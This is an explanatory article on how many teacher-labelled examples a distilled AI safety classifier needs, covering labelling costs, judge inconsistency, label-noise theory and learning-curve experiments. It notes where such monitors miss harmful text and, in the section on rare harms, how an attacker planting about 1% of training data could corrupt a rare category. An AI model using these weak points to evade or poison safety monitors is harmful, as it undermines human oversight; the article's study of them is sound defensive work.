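# How many labelled examples a distilled safety classifier needs, and what the teacher's labels cost

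## Teachers, students and what a label is

A safety classifier is a program that classifies text as harmful or harmless. Companies and researchers use safety classifiers to monitor what AI models write and to test the models before release. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, can also do this, but running such a big model on every text is comparatively slow and expensive. Distillation reduces the expense by training a much smaller model, the student, on a limited set of examples labelled by a large model, the teacher. The student learns to classify text as the teacher would, and the result is called a distilled safety classifier.

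A student can cost far less per judgement than its teacher. *SAGE* (2026) describes a student that grades relevance rather than safety and produces tens of millions of grades a day. Its teacher costs 92 times as much per judgement, and a human grader costs at least 154 times as much. But someone must first decide how many of the teacher's labels to buy, and pay for them.

### From raw texts to a working classifier

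da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, document every step of one such project. They began by collecting texts: about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, minus any exact copies of prompts in their test data.

The teacher then labelled the collection. The researchers chose Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, because it did best of the candidates when tested against independent labels. It processed each prompt once and returned either "safe" or a hazard code, which the researchers mapped to seven categories of harm. At 3.4 prompts a second on a small graphics card, the job took 7.9 hours. The researchers also corrected the teacher's known errors. It tended to miss personal data, for instance, so they added that label to 1,711 synthetic records that had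 been generated to contain such data.

The researchers then trained the students, adjusting each one's parameters until its predictions came close to the teacher's labels. The students ranged from a simple word-frequency model to a language model with half a billion parameters. About 68% of the prompts were labelled "safe", and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so the researchers gave the rare categories extra weight. Without that weighting, one small student caught 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%.

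Da Cruz Filho and colleagues checked the students against a gold set, meaning examples with labels that do not come from the teacher. The set had 6,361 prompts, 600 of them harmless. If the teacher had labelled these too, the scores would have measured only how closely the students matched the teacher. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing LLM applications, recommends that organisations "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against human annotations. The gold set falls somewhat short of that ideal because the researchers mapped the categories of existing benchmarks onto their own seven and did not check the mapping against human judgement.

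In the last step, the student classifies prompts in large volumes. One of the students, with 66 million parameters, takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor, while models of the teacher's size take seconds.

### Two jobs in testing

In safety testing, a student can score outputs that the tested model has already produced. The AILuminate benchmark, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way but uses a panel of larger evaluators. Software sends 12,000 prompts to the tested system, and the panel marks whether each response violates the benchmark's rules. People rate only a small number of responses, to check and improve the evaluators (*AILuminate*, 2025). A single study can involve many verdicts, such as the 213,816 that Llama Guard 3 gave on model answers in *SafeStart* (2026).

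A student can also run before the tested model has produced any output. It reads only the prompt and predicts whether the model would answer it harmfully, so that testers can send the model the prompts most likely to expose a fault. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a filter of this kind in *DistillSeq*. They sent each training prompt to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored the replies with an online toxicity detector, and trained the student on each prompt paired with its outcome.

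In output scoring, a label is a judgement about a text, whereas in prompt selection the tested model is the teacher and the label records how it responded to a prompt. A vicious-looking prompt that the model always refuses should be labelled "harmless", because sending it again would teach the tester nothing. These labels apply only to the model that produced them, and an update to that model can make them wrong.

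### Asking the judge again, or asking the tested model again

Testers often repeat a measurement, and the meaning of the result depends on what they repeat. If they show a judge the same text again, any change in the verdict is judging error. They can also resend a prompt to the tested model, which writes a new answer each time. The share of harmful answers over many attempts is then what they want to measure.

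LLM judges can give inconsistent verdicts even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges rate the quality of the same answers ten times at that setting. On one benchmark of paired answers, the steadiest judge flipped 0.13% of its verdicts; the highest rate for any judge was 9.7%. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) made a smaller but cleaner measurement for safety labels, using prompts to which a tested model had given five answers that were identical down to the last character. The judge, running at its default temperature, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with one tested model and for 9 of 154 with another.

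Taking a majority vote over several calls reduces this kind of scatter, but it does not help with errors that the judge makes consistently. If a judge mislabels a text seven times in ten, a vote of three independent calls is wrong 78% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts a judge's consistency with itself at 86% at temperature 1 and agreement between different judges at only 76%, which suggests that the choice of judge can matter more than the variation between one judge's calls. Because a consistent judge can still be wrong, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which each judge scored every answer three times, reports self-consistency separately from agreement with people.

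When testers repeat the prompt, the variation belongs to the tested model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. In symbols,

p(x) = Pr(an answer to prompt x is harmful),

and the natural estimate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of answers. One answer yields a yes or a no, while p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to each of four models 20 times, at several temperatures, and the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

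Detecting rare behaviour takes far more attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. When the model gave one answer per request, choosing the most probable word at each step, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% drew at least one. Some of that rise may be judging error. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests. Variation in the model's answers is therefore hard to separate from judging error. AILuminate's developers list the two as distinct causes of uncertainty in its grades, and say evaluator error is the largest they have observed.

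### Hard labels and soft labels

A hard label puts an example into one class, "harmful" or "harmless". A soft label is a number between 0 and 1. For a fixed text, it can be the teacher's confidence or the share of its votes for "harmful". For a prompt in a selection task, it can be the estimated p(x).

Yang and colleagues called GPT-3.5 ten times per prompt and gave the prompt a hard label of "harmful" if more than six of the ten answers were toxic. This discards the difference between seven toxic answers and ten, and between six and none. Labels near the cut-off are also close to random. If a prompt truly draws toxic answers 70% of the time, ten calls have only a 65% chance of producing seven or more, so about a third of such prompts will be mislabelled. A soft label of 0.6 or 0.7 would have the same sampling error, but a small difference would not reverse the class.

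### Measuring a student

The usual measures all come from a confusion table, which compares the classifier's decisions with the gold labels. The table below shows da Cruz Filho and colleagues' results for their half-billion-parameter student and its teacher, with the seven categories merged into a single decision to flag a prompt or let it pass.

| Gold label | Student flags | Student passes | Teacher flags | Teacher passes |
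|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (5,761) | 4,078 | 1,683 | 4,241 | 1,520 |
| Harmless (600) | 23 | 577 | 29 | 571 |

For the student, the counts give:

- Accuracy, the share of all examples with the correct verdict: (4,078 + 577) / 6,361 = 73.2%.
- Recall, the share of harmful examples that the student flags: 4,078 / 5,761 = 70.8%.
- False-positive rate, the share of harmless examples that it flags: 23 / 600 = 3.8%.
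- Precision, the share of flagged examples that really are harmful: 4,078 / 4,101 = 99.4%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 0.83 for the harmful class. Treating "harmless" as the class to find gives 0.40.
- Macro-F1, the plain average of F1 over the classes: (0.83 + 0.40) / 2, or about 0.62. A rare class counts as much as a common one.

The high precision means little because nine in ten prompts in this gold set are harmful, and precision depends on the base rate, the share of harmful examples in the data. Suppose the same student reads 10,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, with the same recall and false-positive rate. It would flag about 71 harmful texts and about 380 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to 16%. Recall and false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, so they are safer to use when estimating real-world performance from a gold set.

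Most students output a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AILuminate's developers chose to keep the false-safe rate (the share of violating responses that pass as safe, or one minus recall) low and accept many false alarms in exchange.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement is the share of examples on which student and teacher give the same label. Measuring it requires no human labels, but it can be high even when the classifier is poor. In the table above, the teacher misses 1,520 harmful prompts (26% of them) and has an accuracy of 75.6%. A student that copied it perfectly would have 100% agreement, with the same accuracy and the same misses. If student and teacher differ on a share d of the gold examples, their accuracies can differ by at most d. At 95% agreement on those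 examples, a student of this teacher must therefore have an accuracy between about 71% and 81%.

A lopsided base rate can also inflate agreement. In a 54-item pilot, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared an LLM judge's safety-risk labels with those of the study's author. They matched on 72.2% of the items. Answering "no risk" every time would have matched on 79.6%, because the author had marked only 11 items as risky, and the judge found none of them. The sample is tiny and the reference labels come from one person, but a larger sample wouldn't remove the effect of the base rate.

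Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of each label. Kappa was 0.14 in the pilot. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a better judge, whose safety labels matched human ones on 91.9% of one dataset and 93.0% of another. Kappa was higher on the first dataset (0.838) than on the second (0.766), because chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement on the first and 70% on the second.

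For prompt selection, the gap between agreement and accuracy is smaller, because the student is meant to predict the tested model's behaviour. The remaining gap comes from errors in scoring the answers and from chance, since each prompt is sampled only a few times. Yang and colleagues checked their toxicity detector against 1,000 human-reviewed comments, and it was right on 92.3% of them.

### What the whole thing costs

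The costs of a distilled classifier add up as follows:

total cost = examples × calls per example × price per call + training + the cost of using the classifier and of its mistakes

The total number of calls is the number of examples times the calls made for each, so a budget of 10,000 calls covers 10,000 examples with one call each or 1,000 examples with ten. Yang and colleagues put the cost of labelling 4,000 prompts at $48, or 1.2 cents per prompt, but this counts only one call for each. Their labelling procedure made ten, which would cost $480 at the same rate.

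The effect of a mistake depends on what the student is used for. When it scores outputs, a miss leaves harmful text undetected and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. When it selects prompts, a miss discards a useful test and a false alarm wastes one call to the model being tested.

No single number of examples minimises this sum for everyone, because the best number depends heavily on the test volume, which is the number of items the finished classifier will handle. At the price ratio in SAGE, and with one teacher call per label, a student recovers the cost of its labels once it has scored about as many items as the teacher labelled. A team with only 5,000 outputs to score might as well give them all to the teacher, while a service that scores millions a day could benefit from a large training set even if the last labels improved the student only slightly. The gain from those last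 labels depends on the task and on the student's learning curve, the plot of its score against the number of labels. When the base rate is low, false alarms are the main expense. If the teacher consistently misses certain kinds of item, the student learns to miss them too, however many labels the teacher supplies.

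## What theory predicts about more labels and wrong labels

Learning curves often have a simple shape: the error falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off above zero. The usual formula for this is a power law with an offset:

error(n) = e + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training labels, and error(n) is the share of new examples that the student gets wrong after training on them. The offset e is the error that remains however many labels of the same kind the buyer adds, so accuracy plateaus at 1 − e. This remaining error can come from ambiguous texts, patterns the student is too small to learn, and mistakes it copies from its teacher. More labels can reduce the other term. Its size depends on a, and the exponent b determines how fast it shrinks.

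Doubling n multiplies the removable part of the error by 2^(−b). With b = 0.25 that factor is 0.84, so if e is near zero, doubling the labels removes about 16% of the error. A student with a 10% error rate would improve to 8.4%, and after another doubling to 7.1%. But if e accounts for 6 of those 10 percentage points, the first doubling reduces only the other 4, and the error falls from 10% to 9.4%.

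The exponent makes a large difference to the bill:

| Exponent b | Removable error eliminated by one doubling | Labels needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times as many |
| 0.25 | 16% | 16 times as many |
| 0.35 | 22% | 7 times as many |
| 0.7 | 38% | 2.7 times as many |

### Evidence for the power law

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the studies behind this formula. In several comparisons, often with decision trees, it fitted measured curves better than other formulas. For deep neural networks, Hestness and colleagues found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35. Another group fitted the version with an offset and got exponents from 0.3 to 0.7. But in a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, at least one formula fitted well in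 86 cases, and the power law was the best fit in only 13 of them. An exponential curve was the best fit in 64. Viering and Loog note that the deep-learning studies rarely tested alternatives, and they consider the power law only a good candidate.

One explanation for the power law is that texts come in many kinds, a few common and most rare. If the student handles a kind correctly after seeing one labelled example of it, it soon covers the common kinds, and its remaining errors are on the rare ones. If the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the share of texts whose kind the student has not seen falls as n^(−β/(1+β)), where n is the number of labelled examples. With β = 1/3, the exponent is 0.25. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) traces this relation to research on human repair and assembly work and to machine learning. If each example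 instead removed a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty, the curve would be exponential and would flatten much sooner. Other mechanisms produce power laws of the same shape, so a good fit does not establish that this explanation is correct.

The formula can fail at both ends of the curve. With very few examples, a neural network may do no better than guessing. With many, the plateau is hard to locate. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fitted the formula to a classifier trained on up to 2,818 LLM-written examples and got a plateau of 99.9% accuracy. They reject that figure because a second LLM disagreed with about 3% of the test labels. Fixing the plateau at 94%, 96% or 98% gave almost as good a fit.

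Some models also get worse with more data, or improve suddenly. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that about 14% of the learning curves in a large database departed significantly from a steadily flattening improvement. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for a simple type of neural network. The data were tables rather than text, so these rates may not apply to language models.

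"Scaling laws" for large language models are also power laws, but they are poor forecasts for a small classifier. In the work by Kaplan and colleagues that Viering and Loog review, the power law holds only if model size and computing time grow with the data, whereas a distilled classifier usually has a fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues also predict loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the right answer and can improve without changing any verdicts. A scaling law for distillation also includes the teacher's quality, but if its data come from students that predict the next word, it does not supply a, b or e for a student that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless".

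### How far the teacher limits the student

Let A be the teacher's accuracy on a gold set and g the agreement between student and teacher. In a two-class task, the student is right if it agrees with a correct teacher or disagrees with a wrong one. If it departs from the teacher equally often in both situations, then

student accuracy = g·A + (1 − g)(1 − A).

With g = 0.94 and A = 0.90, this is 0.846 + 0.006, or about 85%. Under this assumption the student cannot be more accurate than the teacher, because nine in ten of its disagreements with the teacher replace a correct label with a wrong one.

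This is not the same as assuming that student and teacher make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, even a perfect student would agree with this teacher on only 90% of texts, so 94% agreement would be impossible. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the general relation for a teacher that flips a share h of its labels at random:

disagreement = h + (1 − 2h) × the student's true error.

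The teacher is wrong on 10% of texts, and a student that agrees with it on 94% differs from it on only 6%. The student must therefore repeat the teacher's mistakes on at least 4% of texts.

More generally, if q is the share of disagreements in which the teacher is wrong, the student's accuracy is A + (1 − g)(2q − 1). The student is more accurate than the teacher whenever q is more than one half.

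A student can avoid some of its teacher's errors because it learns patterns that cover many examples. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 similar threats and wrongly marks 100 of them, scattered among the rest, as safe. To reproduce those errors, the student would need some way to tell the 100 from the other 900. Unless it memorises them one by one, it will learn to label all such threats as harmful.

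Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, report a student that recognised biased wording in news better than its teachers did. They trained a model with about 130 million parameters on about 34,000 sentences, each labelled by majority vote of three LLMs. They tested it on 1,000 sentences from an expert-labelled dataset, using the Matthews correlation, which takes in all four cells of the confusion table and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The student scored 0.662 and the three teachers scored 0.569, 0.588 and 0.614, which the researchers report as an advantage of 5 to 9%.

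But the student learned from the majority vote, which scored 0.639 on its own, so the student beat its actual source of labels by only 0.023. A difference that small, from one training run and 1,000 test sentences, could be due to chance.

*Learning with Less* (Li, Nag and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison because a single LLM supplied the training labels. The researchers used five datasets, ranging from medical papers to short biographies, and trained students on randomly selected teacher labels. Averaged over three runs, the students were more accurate than the teacher on every dataset, by 0.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The gains were largest on the two datasets where the teacher was least accurate, at 56% and 59%. The students had some outside help, because the researchers used correctly labelled validation data to select the final models. None of the five tasks concerned safety,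 but the results are good evidence that a student can be more accurate than its teacher.

### What random errors cost

Random label errors make the right rule harder to find, but with unlimited labels they would not change the rule that a student learns. If the teacher flips each label with probability h, a perfect rule disagrees with a share h of the labels, and a rule with true error ε disagrees with a share h + ε(1 − 2h). The perfect rule still has the lowest disagreement, but the gap between the two rules shrinks from ε to ε(1 − 2h). The number of examples needed to detect a difference between two rates is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the training set must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2h)².

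Angluin and Laird introduced this model of noise in 1988. In the version that Diochnos proves, a student that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will have an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ 2·ln(2M/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2h)²),

where M is the number of rules it can choose from and one of them is perfect. The table shows the penalty relative to h = 0.

| Share of labels flipped, h | Labels needed, relative to h = 0 | What 10,000 labels are worth |
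|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.56 times | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 times | 3,600 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 400 |

These ratios are more useful than the formula's absolute numbers. A student with 66 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has so many possible settings that the formula requires about 590 billion clean labels to guarantee a 5% error. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a student of that size on a collection of roughly 97,000 prompts. The formula's number is enough for any mix of texts, including the least favourable, and practical students need far fewer labels.

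If label noise acts like a smaller training set, moderate noise does limited damage on a power-law curve. With b = 0.25, the removable error rises by 12% at h = 0.1 and 29% at h = 0.2, but more than doubles at h = 0.4. At h = 0.1, removing every wrong label would help only as much as having 1.56 times as many labels. Having the teacher label each text three times and taking a vote triples the labelling cost, so labelling new texts is better value if those texts are free.

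Teachers rarely make both kinds of error equally often. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) extends the result to different flip rates for the two classes, as long as both are below one half. The teacher in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test missed 26.4% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless ones. If these errors were random, using the higher rate as the bound would give a penalty of about 4.5 times.

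### Errors with a pattern

Two teachers can both be 90% accurate and produce very different students. If a teacher gets a random tenth of its labels wrong, its student can approach perfect accuracy given enough labels. Suppose instead that the teacher's errors are all veiled threats, which make up a tenth of all texts and which it always labels as harmless. A student that learns this error will level off at 90%.

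The effect of wrong labels depends mainly on whether the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of text. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" when it meets this condition. A student that learns the most common label will exaggerate its teacher's tendencies. If the teacher mislabels 40% of some kind of text, the student can learn to label all of it correctly, but if the teacher mislabels 60%, the student will label all of it wrongly and do worse than its teacher.

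A pattern in the label errors therefore does not by itself prevent learning. Diochnos shows that the number of labels need not rise even if an adversary chooses which labels to flip, as long as chance determines which ones the adversary can reach and the probability of reaching each is below one half. Patterned errors may still do more harm than random ones when the training set is limited. When Khan and Misri corrupted 20% of their labels, swapping easily confused answers reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random errors did.

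LLM teachers make errors in a consistent direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which models trained mainly to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text as abusive, while models tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much. Each tendency persisted across several datasets and prompts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* reports that a Mistral model labelled 60.4% of non-hateful texts as hate speech. The noise theorem does not apply when the error rate is above one half. None of the four prompting strategies in that study fixed the errors for all the models.

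The student's training results will not reveal consistent labelling mistakes. When errors are purely random, the best student's disagreement with the labels estimates h, because the student cannot predict which labels are wrong. But the student learns to copy a consistent mistake, so disagreement stays low and the labels look clean. Finding the mistake takes a gold set that contains enough texts of the affected kind.

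### Rare harms

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 random texts include about 100 harmful ones, though the number could easily be 85 or 115 by chance. If a tenth of those concern self-harm, the student trains on about ten examples of it. Collecting 1,000 harmful texts this way takes about 100,000 labels, 99,000 of them for harmless text.

Overall error is a poor target when only 1% of texts are harmful, because a student that never flags anything has an error of just 1%. Ensuring that a student misses no more than a fifth of the harmful texts would require an overall error limit of 0.2%. The number of labels in Angluin and Laird's formula grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error limit, so tightening the limit from 5% to 0.2% multiplies the number of labels by 625.

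The teacher's false alarms also do more damage when harmful texts are rare, because a smaller share of its "harmful" labels are correct. With the error rates of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' teacher, the student would get about 74 correct "harmful" labels and about 480 false ones from 10,000 random texts.

An attacker also needs few planted examples to corrupt a rare category. Diochnos presents a proof, originally by Kearns and Li, about an attacker who can plant both texts and labels in the training data. If the attacker plants as many oppositely labelled examples of a rare category as there are real ones, no learning method can tell which label is right. For a category that makes up 1% of texts, the attacker needs to control just under 1% of the training set.

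When harmful texts are rare, one remedy is to filter texts before paying for labels. Horych and colleagues did this for news sentences, only about 10% of which are biased. They used an existing classifier to choose 64,712 sentences from roughly 400,000, half of which it rated as biased. For harmful text at a 1% base rate, a cheap filter that keeps 80% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones would raise the harmful share to 7.5%, so 10,000 labels would cover about 750 harmful texts instead of 100. However, the student's training data would include no examples of the harms that the filter missed. The data would also contain a much higher share of harmful texts than the student would receive in use, so the user would need to adjust its threshold.

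### What soft labels add

Suppose a type of prompt draws harmful answers 70% of the time. If each label records only one answer, the student has to estimate that rate from a mix of yes and no labels, and after 100 such prompts the estimate still has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A single exact soft label of 0.7 gives the rate directly.

The usual training loss for a soft label q and a student's output s is

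−q·log(s) − (1 − q)·log(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = q. Hard labels that come out "harmful" with probability q produce the same loss on average. With unlimited labels, the two methods would therefore lead to the same student. Soft labels reduce the scatter in a limited training set, so their benefit lies in the removable part of the error and not in e. A majority vote or a cut-off has a different effect, because it turns 0.7 into 1 and the student learns the rounded value.

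Soft labels help more when more prompts are borderline. Suppose half of all prompts have q = 0.2 and half have q = 0.8. For estimating the average q, one exact soft label is worth about 2.8 hard ones. If the values are 0.02 and 0.98, it is worth only about 1.1, because a single hard label already gives nearly as much information.

When the soft label is the teacher's confidence, it can also show where errors are likely. Li and colleagues found that labels with higher confidence were generally more accurate. If the stated confidence is right, a label at 0.9 has a 10% chance of being wrong and a label at 0.6 has a 40% chance. By the noise formula, the first is worth 16 times as much as the second as a training example, but hard labels omit this difference. Soft labels don't help when the teacher is confidently wrong. A harm score of 0.02 for a veiled threat trains the student to make the same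 mistake as a hard label of "harmless" would.

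## Experiments that vary the number of labels

The power-law formula has three unknowns, a, b and e, which researchers can estimate for a particular task and student only by experiment. To measure a learning curve, they usually take a pool of labelled examples, draw subsets of increasing size, train a fresh copy of the student on each subset and score all the copies on the same test examples.

### A curve for labels written by an LLM

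Khan and Misri varied the number of training examples for Laya, a student model with about 395 million parameters that sorts short messages. Laya reads a message together with a question that has fixed answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and returns a probability for each answer. An LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote all the examples. The researchers prompted it to write messages that fit a given answer, then had it answer the question without seeing the intended answer. They kept only the messages for which the two answers matched, which left 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. They trained Laya on subsets of different sizes, each of which contained all the smaller ones.

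Before any training on these examples, Laya answered 69.4% of the test questions correctly. The table compares its accuracy after training with that of a much simpler classifier that uses counts of words and short letter sequences.

| Training examples | Laya | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 281 | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 987 | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
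| 2,108 | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

The first 143 examples raised Laya's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or 3.4 points per 100 examples. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points per 100 examples between 564 and 1,413 examples, and by 0.15 points per 100 from 1,413 to the full pool.

Some of the accuracy gains between sizes in the table are too small to trust. Two runs with different random draws of 564 examples scored 78.7% and 80.9%, so the 2.9-point rise to the next size could be partly luck. Most sizes had only one run. The four runs on the full pool all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, but pairs of them gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions on average. Two safety classifiers with the same accuracy could likewise flag quite different texts.

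A small training set also means a shorter training run. Laya trained on its examples four times over, so its parameters were adjusted 12 times with 143 examples and 160 times with the full pool. To separate the two effects, Khan and Misri trained again on 143 and on 564 examples, with about 160 adjustments each. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in both cases, less than the difference between the two ordinary runs at 564 examples. The longer training closed at most a quarter of the gap to the full-pool score, so most of the full pool's advantage probably comes from its extra examples, although one run per size isn't enough to be sure. Longer training also made Laya's probabilities less reliable. With 143 examples, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 6.7 to 20.6 points.

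These measurements do not establish where the curve levels off. The 95% interval for the fitted plateau, 97.8% to 100%, is narrow only because the calculation assumes that the formula is correct. The slope near the full pool is better supported but still uncertain. On the fitted curve, another 100 examples would add 0.11 points, and gaining two more points would require doubling the pool. But between 2,108 and 2,818 examples, the fitted curve rises by about 0.9 points while the measured accuracy fell by 0.2. A single score on 1,065 questions has a standard error of about one point, so the results are consistent with both a slow improvement and a curve that is already flat.

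With 143 examples, the word-count classifier was about 21 points behind Laya, the larger student. With the full pool it was 0.9 points behind, and the 95% interval for that difference (−1.5 to 3.4) includes zero. Laya needed about 859 examples to reach 82%, roughly 600 fewer than the word-count classifier, which needed about 1,451. On messages in several languages, the word-count classifier did better with the full pool, scoring 78.3% against Laya's 74.5%. A team that can afford thousands of labels has good reason to try a classifier this simple before paying to run a larger student.

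The number of examples needed also varied widely between tasks. Laya needed only five examples to come within five points of its final accuracy at judging the sentiment of messages that contained planted instructions, because it was already right 92% of the time before training. Sending multilingual messages to the right department took 200 examples, or about 66 for each possible answer. An average over several categories of harm could hide differences just as large.

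### What wrong labels did to the curve

Khan and Misri also replaced some training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. Random errors could be any wrong answer to the question. Confusable errors were always the wrong answer that earlier versions of Laya had rated most plausible.

| Wrong labels in the full pool | Laya | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
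| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% |

The result for 10% random errors does not rule out harm, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points. By the noise formula in the previous section, 2,818 labels with 10% errors are equivalent to about 1,800 clean ones, which would mean a loss of a little under one point on Laya's clean curve. This experiment could easily have failed to detect a loss of that size.

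Under the formula, a noisy label is worth 36% of a clean one at 20% random errors. Khan and Misri's estimates from the fitted curve were 39% for the full pool and 34% for half of it. Each estimate rests on a single run, so such close agreement is partly luck. At 40% random errors, the formula's value is far too low. It equates the whole pool to about 110 clean examples, but Laya's 78.1% matches its result with roughly 440 clean examples. A likely reason is that the formula assumes two possible labels, while many of these questions have more. Random errors then spread over several wrong answers, so none comes close to outnumbering the right one.

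Confusable errors all fall on the same wrong answer, and at a rate of 20% they lowered the score by 7.4 points. Training on the full pool then worked only as well as training on about 455 clean examples. A harmful-or-harmless label has just one wrong value, so its errors are concentrated in the same way, and this larger loss may be the better guide for safety classifiers. The measured loss may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test questions to find which answers Laya confused.

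Wrong labels also changed Laya's scores. With clean labels, its confidence was on average 6.6 points above its accuracy, and with 20% random errors it was 12.3 points below. Someone who retrains a student on noisier labels and keeps the old threshold could therefore flag a very different share of texts. Part of the shift occurred because Laya's training program sets the confidence level using a reserved portion of the training data, which also contained wrong labels.

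An LLM from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, which is a rough estimate of the error rate in the original labels. By interpolation, errors at that rate in the training data would lower performance by about 0.1 points if they were random and 1.3 points if they were confusable, so cleaner labels would have helped little here.

The conditions were favourable, though. The LLM wrote each message to fit its label, and the filter removed many of the unclear ones, whereas a teacher in distillation has to label existing texts, including unclear ones. The test messages came from the same LLM, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates of training messages. They regard their numbers as lower bounds for real traffic. None of the tasks was to detect harmful text, no person checked the labels, and the researchers ran each noise level on the full pool only once.

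### Curves for safety classifiers

Learning curves for safety data also rise quickly and then flatten. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) trained a student with about 180 million parameters on WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts and responses marked as harmful or harmless. They used 200 labels, 2,000 labels or the whole training set, and averaged the results for the two smaller sizes over three random draws.

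In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at Nvidia used the same dataset to train a student with 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. To produce the reasons for training, they gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, each example with its existing label and had it explain why the label was right. They trained the student on four random draws of examples at each of the smaller training-set sizes.

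The table gives F1 for the harmful class. The students faced different tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Training examples | 180M student, prompts | 180M student, responses | 8B student, average of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.586 | – |
| 500 | – | – | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.780 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.689 | – |
| 2,500 | – | – | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 0.840 |
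| Full set | 0.870 | 0.721 | 0.841 |

Dinută and colleagues found that going from 2,000 labels to the full set of 77,013 prompts raised their student's F1 from 0.828 to 0.870, which removed about a quarter of the shortfall from a perfect score. They nevertheless conclude that the student reaches a plateau at around 2,000 labels, partly because an early trial with 20,000 brought no significant improvement. Each doubling added about 0.024 to F1 between 200 and 2,000 labels, and about 0.008 after that. At 1.2 cents each, the price Yang and colleagues gave for a single call, the extra 75,000 labels would cost about $900. Whether the gain is worth that much depends on the test volume.

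The 8-billion-parameter student did as well with 5,000 examples as with the full set. Much of the improvement up to that point, however, came from longer training. Each student made five passes through its examples in batches of 32, which meant about 80 adjustments with 500 examples and about 780 with 5,000. With 500 examples, the student scored 0.746, below the 0.774 that the same model scored before any training as a safety classifier. When Sreedhar and colleagues gave a student 50 passes through 500 examples, it scored 0.828, closing 87% of the gap between 500 and 5,000 examples. Longer training closed at most 23% of the gap for Laya. The 50-pass result comes from one set of 500 examples, but it is a good reason to try longer training before buying more labels.

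Sreedhar and colleagues credit the written reasons for their student needing few labelled examples. Their main comparison doesn't test this directly, because they trained the student without reasons only on the full set, where it scored 0.832. It might have done nearly as well with 5,000 examples. Reasons also cost money, because the teacher has to write a long explanation instead of a single word, and the student takes 2.7 times as long per item. Cutting the reasons to one sentence reduced that to 1.35 times and left the average score unchanged at 0.841.

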